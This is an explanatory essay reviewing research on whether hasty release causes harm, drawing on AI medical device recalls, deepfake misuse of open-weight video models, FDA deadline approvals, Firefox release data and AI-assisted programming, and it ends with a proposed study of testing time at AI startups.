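In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

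Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the same route. This may partly reflect how new the AI devices were. If the FDA cleared a device in 2023, any recall by November 2024 came less than two years later.

The study's survival figures, which allow for this, also show that the risk was highest in the first year, when 3.4% of devices had a recall. The figures imply that the risk then fell to about 1.6% a year for two years, and to 0.9% a year for the next two. Haste would produce early recalls, but faults in carefully tested devices also tend to appear when hospitals begin using them.

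The comparison between devices is more informative. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. If 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, this would imply a recall rate of about 8% for devices without it.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, but they did not measure launch speed, and they call for further study.

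Differences in how widely the devices were used could explain much of this gap. Suppose a faulty device has a 5% chance each year of failing noticeably in any one hospital. The chance that somebody notices within a year is 40% if ten hospitals use it and over 99% if 100 do. Listed companies accounted for almost 99% of the recalled units, so their devices were probably in much wider use. The gap is therefore not good evidence that small private companies make safer products.

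A recall is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it happens only when someone finds the fault and acts on it. A manufacturer that ignores complaints may have no recalls. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, though a company selling AI software would usually fix a fault with such an update.

A later study found weaker evidence that validated devices are recalled less often. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until August 2024 or their recall. Manufacturers recalled 43, half of them within 458 days. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies. But the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with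 anything from a slightly lower rate to one three and a half times as high.

The abstract's conclusion, that missing information was associated with more recalls, is stronger than that interval supports. The statistical method is designed to pull weak effects towards zero, which may account for some of the difference from the earlier result. The two studies' intervals overlap, so their results are compatible, but neither independently confirms the other because both draw on the FDA's records of largely the same devices.

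Ren, Fraser and Caiani also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use were recalled at about 3.3 times the rate of other devices, with an interval from just under 1 to 10.7. If that estimate is right, a company should test its product with the people who will use it, as well as check the product's answers.

Neither study measured speed. A company might skip validation to release a device sooner, but it could also validate a device quickly, or spend years developing one and never validate it.

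### How release choices relate to misuse

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines which AI models people use to make sexual images and videos of others without their consent. It compares two image generators released within four months of each other in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed sexual images from its training data and blocked explicit requests. Researchers later got around some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make such images of real people. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, and other developers soon built tools on it that could make sexual images of anyone from a few ordinary photographs.

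The comparison is between products of roughly the same type, but it includes only two. Stable Diffusion was also free to download and modify, so wider use may explain some of the difference.

Kamachee and colleagues counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in searches of three ordinary and three sexual forums on Reddit. They did the same for models on Civitai, a site where people share modified versions, and on an archive of it. The table shows each of four families' share of the total for all ten.

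| Model family | Ordinary Reddit forums | Sexual Reddit forums | Ordinary models on Civitai and archive | Sexual models on Civitai and archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| LTX-Video | 11% | 0.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 4% | 0.2% | 14% | 0.7% |

This is better evidence than a count of incidents because it compares each model's share of sexual material with its general popularity. On both Reddit and Civitai, Wan is over-represented in sexual material and Mochi 1 is rare in it. The result for LTX-Video depends on the site, as it appears under-represented in sexual material on Reddit but over-represented on Civitai. Among finished videos on Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual ones and 91% of the rest, so its lead in sexual videos there is almost entirely due to its general popularity.

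The searches counted sexual material in general, much of which may involve no real person. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's popularity for making sexual material in general is a reasonable guide to its popularity for making sexual material of real people. All ten model families also have open weights, so the figures can't show how much publishing the weights adds to misuse.

The study supports the view that a developer's safeguards and method of release affect misuse. It doesn't measure how long developers spent on testing.

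### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best evidence on whether faster release causes more harm comes from drug regulation. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Drug companies began paying fees for the reviews, and the FDA risked losing much of that money if it missed the deadlines.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. For high-priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. For other drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it to ten. That shift makes it very unlikely that the bunching was a coincidence.

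They then examined what happened to 337 drugs after approval, comparing those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at any other time. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious safety label. Their odds of leaving the market for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the exact size of the second figure deserves less weight.

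The difficulty of some drugs is not a convincing explanation on its own, though the study can't rule out every difference between the drugs. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and also be more dangerous, but the most difficult ones should have missed the deadline, and drugs that missed it were in the comparison group. Carpenter and colleagues also adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition.

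A 2008 article by Carpenter and two other researchers had reported a similar pattern, but FDA officials disputed its data. The researchers stood by the pattern, and the 2012 study found it again over a longer period. It also held when they changed the length of the window before the deadline or matched the drugs more closely. They promised to publish their data and code so that critics could repeat the analysis.

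Carpenter and colleagues think the damage occurs in the last stage of the FDA's review, when reviewers should be settling the warnings on the label and planning how to manage the drug's risks. A short review doesn't seem to have been the problem, because a drug approved in month 12 had spent longer under review than one approved in month eight. The researchers also note that deadlines could still do more good than harm, because patients get useful drugs sooner.

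Informal deadlines seem to have a similar effect. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen, Gurun and Li examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. They found that 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. The drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, than comparable drugs.

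The countries have different official deadlines, so those deadlines would not produce a shared rush in December. Cohen, Gurun and Li think regulators want to finish pending work before a new period begins. In years with few approvals before December, the December surge was larger and the drugs approved that month had even more adverse effects, as one would expect if haste were the cause. The researchers found no sign that drugs approved in December were more novel, or that companies timed their applications to get a hurried review.

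They roughly estimate that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting the same drugs sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, hurried approvals could improve public health on balance. Among other remedies, they propose that regulators review some of the drugs from busy periods again before final approval. Similarly, a young company could have someone who didn't work on a launch recheck any decision made in the last week before the launch.

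### Software that changes every few weeks

Software companies used to release a new version every year or so, and many now release one every few weeks. Mozilla made this change with its Firefox web browser. Foutse Khomh and other researchers compared Firefox versions from before and after the change. They found no significant rise in bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs sooner, but users experienced crashes earlier after opening the program.

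*Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues, 2021) studied 420 open-source projects with rapid release cycles, typically of ten days. It found no significant difference between shorter and longer cycles in how quickly developers fixed bugs, what share they fixed or how many bugs survived into later versions. The results cover bug repair, not how many bugs developers created or how much damage those bugs did. They also provide little evidence about moving from yearly releases to monthly ones, because no project in the sample had a slow cycle.

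Firefox also provides evidence about rushing changes within a fast release schedule. At the time of the research, a change normally spent six weeks in each of three test versions before public release. Developers could ask to move an urgent change forward and skip some of that testing. Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017) examined 7,267 such requests in *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*

Between 7.9% and 8.8% of the hurried changes introduced a new fault, depending on which version they went into. The share was lowest for changes that went straight into the public version, even though these had the least testing. Mozilla's release managers accepted only the most urgent fixes at that stage and examined them more closely, which probably explains the lower share.

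Faulty and clean changes differed most clearly in size. In the first version that developers could skip to, faulty changes typically had 155 lines of code and clean ones 34. In the public version, the figures were 108 and 27. The study doesn't compare hurried changes with similar ones that went through all the testing, so it doesn't show how many faults the hurry caused. But the size difference suggests that a company in a hurry should keep its changes small.

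AI is making it easier to write more code than anyone can check. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in the summer of 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Those who used AI more reported getting changes to users faster but also reported more instability, which DORA measures by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that exist only to fix an earlier problem.

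According to RedMonk (2025), DORA's estimate compares people with similar traits, workplaces and processes. Heavier users of AI also reported that their organisations performed better. The survey relies on self-reports, and teams whose software is already unstable may turn to AI for help. The survey's measure of instability counts a broken button the same as a leak of patient records if both need an urgent fix.

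Making more changes can cause more failures in total, even if each change is as safe as before. If 4% of changes fail, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 goes from 40 failures to 80. If the failure rate also rises to 7%, it has 140. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled as its programmers used AI, and that the company revised its testing and rollback in response. The article's summary gives no figures for failures.

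Those rates are realistic. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* uses 4% as the industry benchmark and found that the rates at many organisations rose or fell by three percentage points. The slowest industries in its data also reported the best software quality. But DX sells tools for measuring programmers' work, and a bank may have better software than a startup for reasons unrelated to speed.

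### Scientists who race to be first

The race models discussed earlier predict that competition makes companies cut quality to finish sooner. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested a similar prediction among scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In their model, a scientist who keeps working on a project improves its quality but risks losing the race to publish. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush those most.

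Structural biology suits the test unusually well because its public database, the Protein Data Bank, has objective measures of quality for each structure. Hill and Stein found that more scientifically promising structures attracted more competition, were completed faster and were of lower quality.

Competition is a more convincing cause of the low-quality structures than the possibility that promising proteins might be harder to study. Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The pattern was weaker in that group, although the proteins should have been no easier for them. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion for the period since 1971.

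The penalty for finishing second was smaller than one might expect. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that the second team to finish was nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and that its papers received 21% fewer citations. If a market divided customers in the same proportion as those citations, the first company would get about 56% and the second 44%. In Qi's main example, the first company got 70%. Scientists rushed for a smaller advantage than that, so a founder who believes the winner takes most of the market may be under more pressure to rush.

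A poor protein structure wastes other scientists' time and may mislead them, but it rarely hurts anyone directly. The study is good evidence that races reduce quality but only indirect evidence about injuries.

### Frequent releases and hurried releases

The results for software and drugs are less contradictory than they look because Firefox's developers made many small, reversible changes, while the FDA made one large decision about each drug and could undo it only after patients had taken it.

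Suppose the clinic company makes 12 changes to its assistant and each has a 5% chance of introducing a fault. It should expect 0.6 faults whether it releases them together or separately. But if it releases them together and one is faulty, engineers checking them one at a time will have to examine six or seven, on average, to find it. If the company releases one change a week and staff notice the fault within days, they know which change to reverse, and patients keep the benefit of the others.

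This advantage depends on noticing faults quickly. Firefox users see a crash at once, but a clinic may not hear of a missed emergency for a month. By then the company would have released four more changes, and its engineers would again have to work out which of several changes caused the fault. A company should therefore be slower to change how its assistant recognises emergencies than how it displays the calendar.

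Deadlines also differ in what happens to unfinished work. Firefox had a release date every six weeks, but a feature that wasn't ready could wait for the next one. The release managers became stricter as the date approached. The FDA risked losing money if it missed a deadline, which gave it a reason to finish a review even if the last questions didn't have good answers.

The clinic company's meeting with investors in week 28 is more like the FDA's deadline. The founders can make it more like Firefox's by fixing the date but not the contents. They would show whatever had passed its tests by then and leave the rest for a later release.

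### How far the results apply to a young AI company

| Evidence | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices | AI products, patients at risk and little testing before sale | Recalls depend on how widely hospitals use a device and who looks for faults |
| Open-weight video models | Developers choose the safeguards, and strangers bear the harm | People misuse the models deliberately, and nobody can withdraw them |
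| Drug approvals | A fixed date, unfinished checks and harm to patients | A regulator makes the decision, after years of trials |
| Firefox and open-source projects | Software that developers can change and withdraw quickly | Most bugs are visible and rarely injure anyone |
| AI-assisted programming | Small teams can now change a product faster than they can check it | The evidence concerns failed releases, not harm to users |
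| Protein structures | Rivals race and fear coming second | The result is poor research, not injured customers |

The findings on deadlines and races probably apply best to AI companies, because they concern how people behave under pressure. A founder who has promised a launch date is tempted to shorten the final checks, just as a drug reviewer with a deadline is. But the exact figures don't transfer, so the drug data don't imply that a rushed clinic assistant would have seven times the odds of a serious failure.

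The software results apply to a young company only if it has what made frequent releases workable at Mozilla: automated tests, successive groups of early users and people with the authority to refuse a change. A company with none of these could copy the six-week schedule but would be unlikely to get the same reliability.

### A study that would answer the question

Researchers could recruit AI companies before launch. Each company would record its testing plan, and the researchers would count the weeks of planned testing it skipped. After launch, independent testers would spend the same number of hours on every product, and each company would report how many exchanges users had with its product.

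The researchers could then estimate

log(*F*/*E*) = *a* + *bH* + *c*

where *F* is the expected number of serious failures, *E* the number of exchanges, *H* the weeks of testing skipped and *c* an adjustment for the type of product. Dividing by *E* stops a popular product from looking dangerous only because many people use it. The number *b* measures the effect of haste. If it were 0.1, each skipped week would go with about 11% more failures per exchange.

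That would still not prove that haste caused the failures, since a careless founder may skip tests and also write poor instructions for the assistant. A funder could solve this problem by offering to pay for four more weeks of testing at half the companies, chosen at random, and leaving the others to follow their own plans. If the products with extra testing failed less often, the testing would be the likely reason. The study should also record what each company did in those weeks.

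A study comparing shorter and longer testing would have to be large if the outcome it measured were serious harm. Suppose 2% of ordinary launches cause serious harm and four more weeks of testing halve that rate. Researchers would need about 2,300 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Testing the products directly would require far fewer companies. If independent testers could make 30% of ordinary products fail dangerously, and 20% of products that had received extra testing, about 290 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The scan of apps built with Lovable similarly checked every app for the same weakness instead of waiting for someone to steal data.

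Companies have little reason to volunteer their testing records and usage figures, which could embarrass them or help someone sue. An insurer could require both as a condition of coverage and give them to researchers without the companies' names. It would also have reason to pay for the study, because it could use the results to decide how much less to charge a company that tests for longer.
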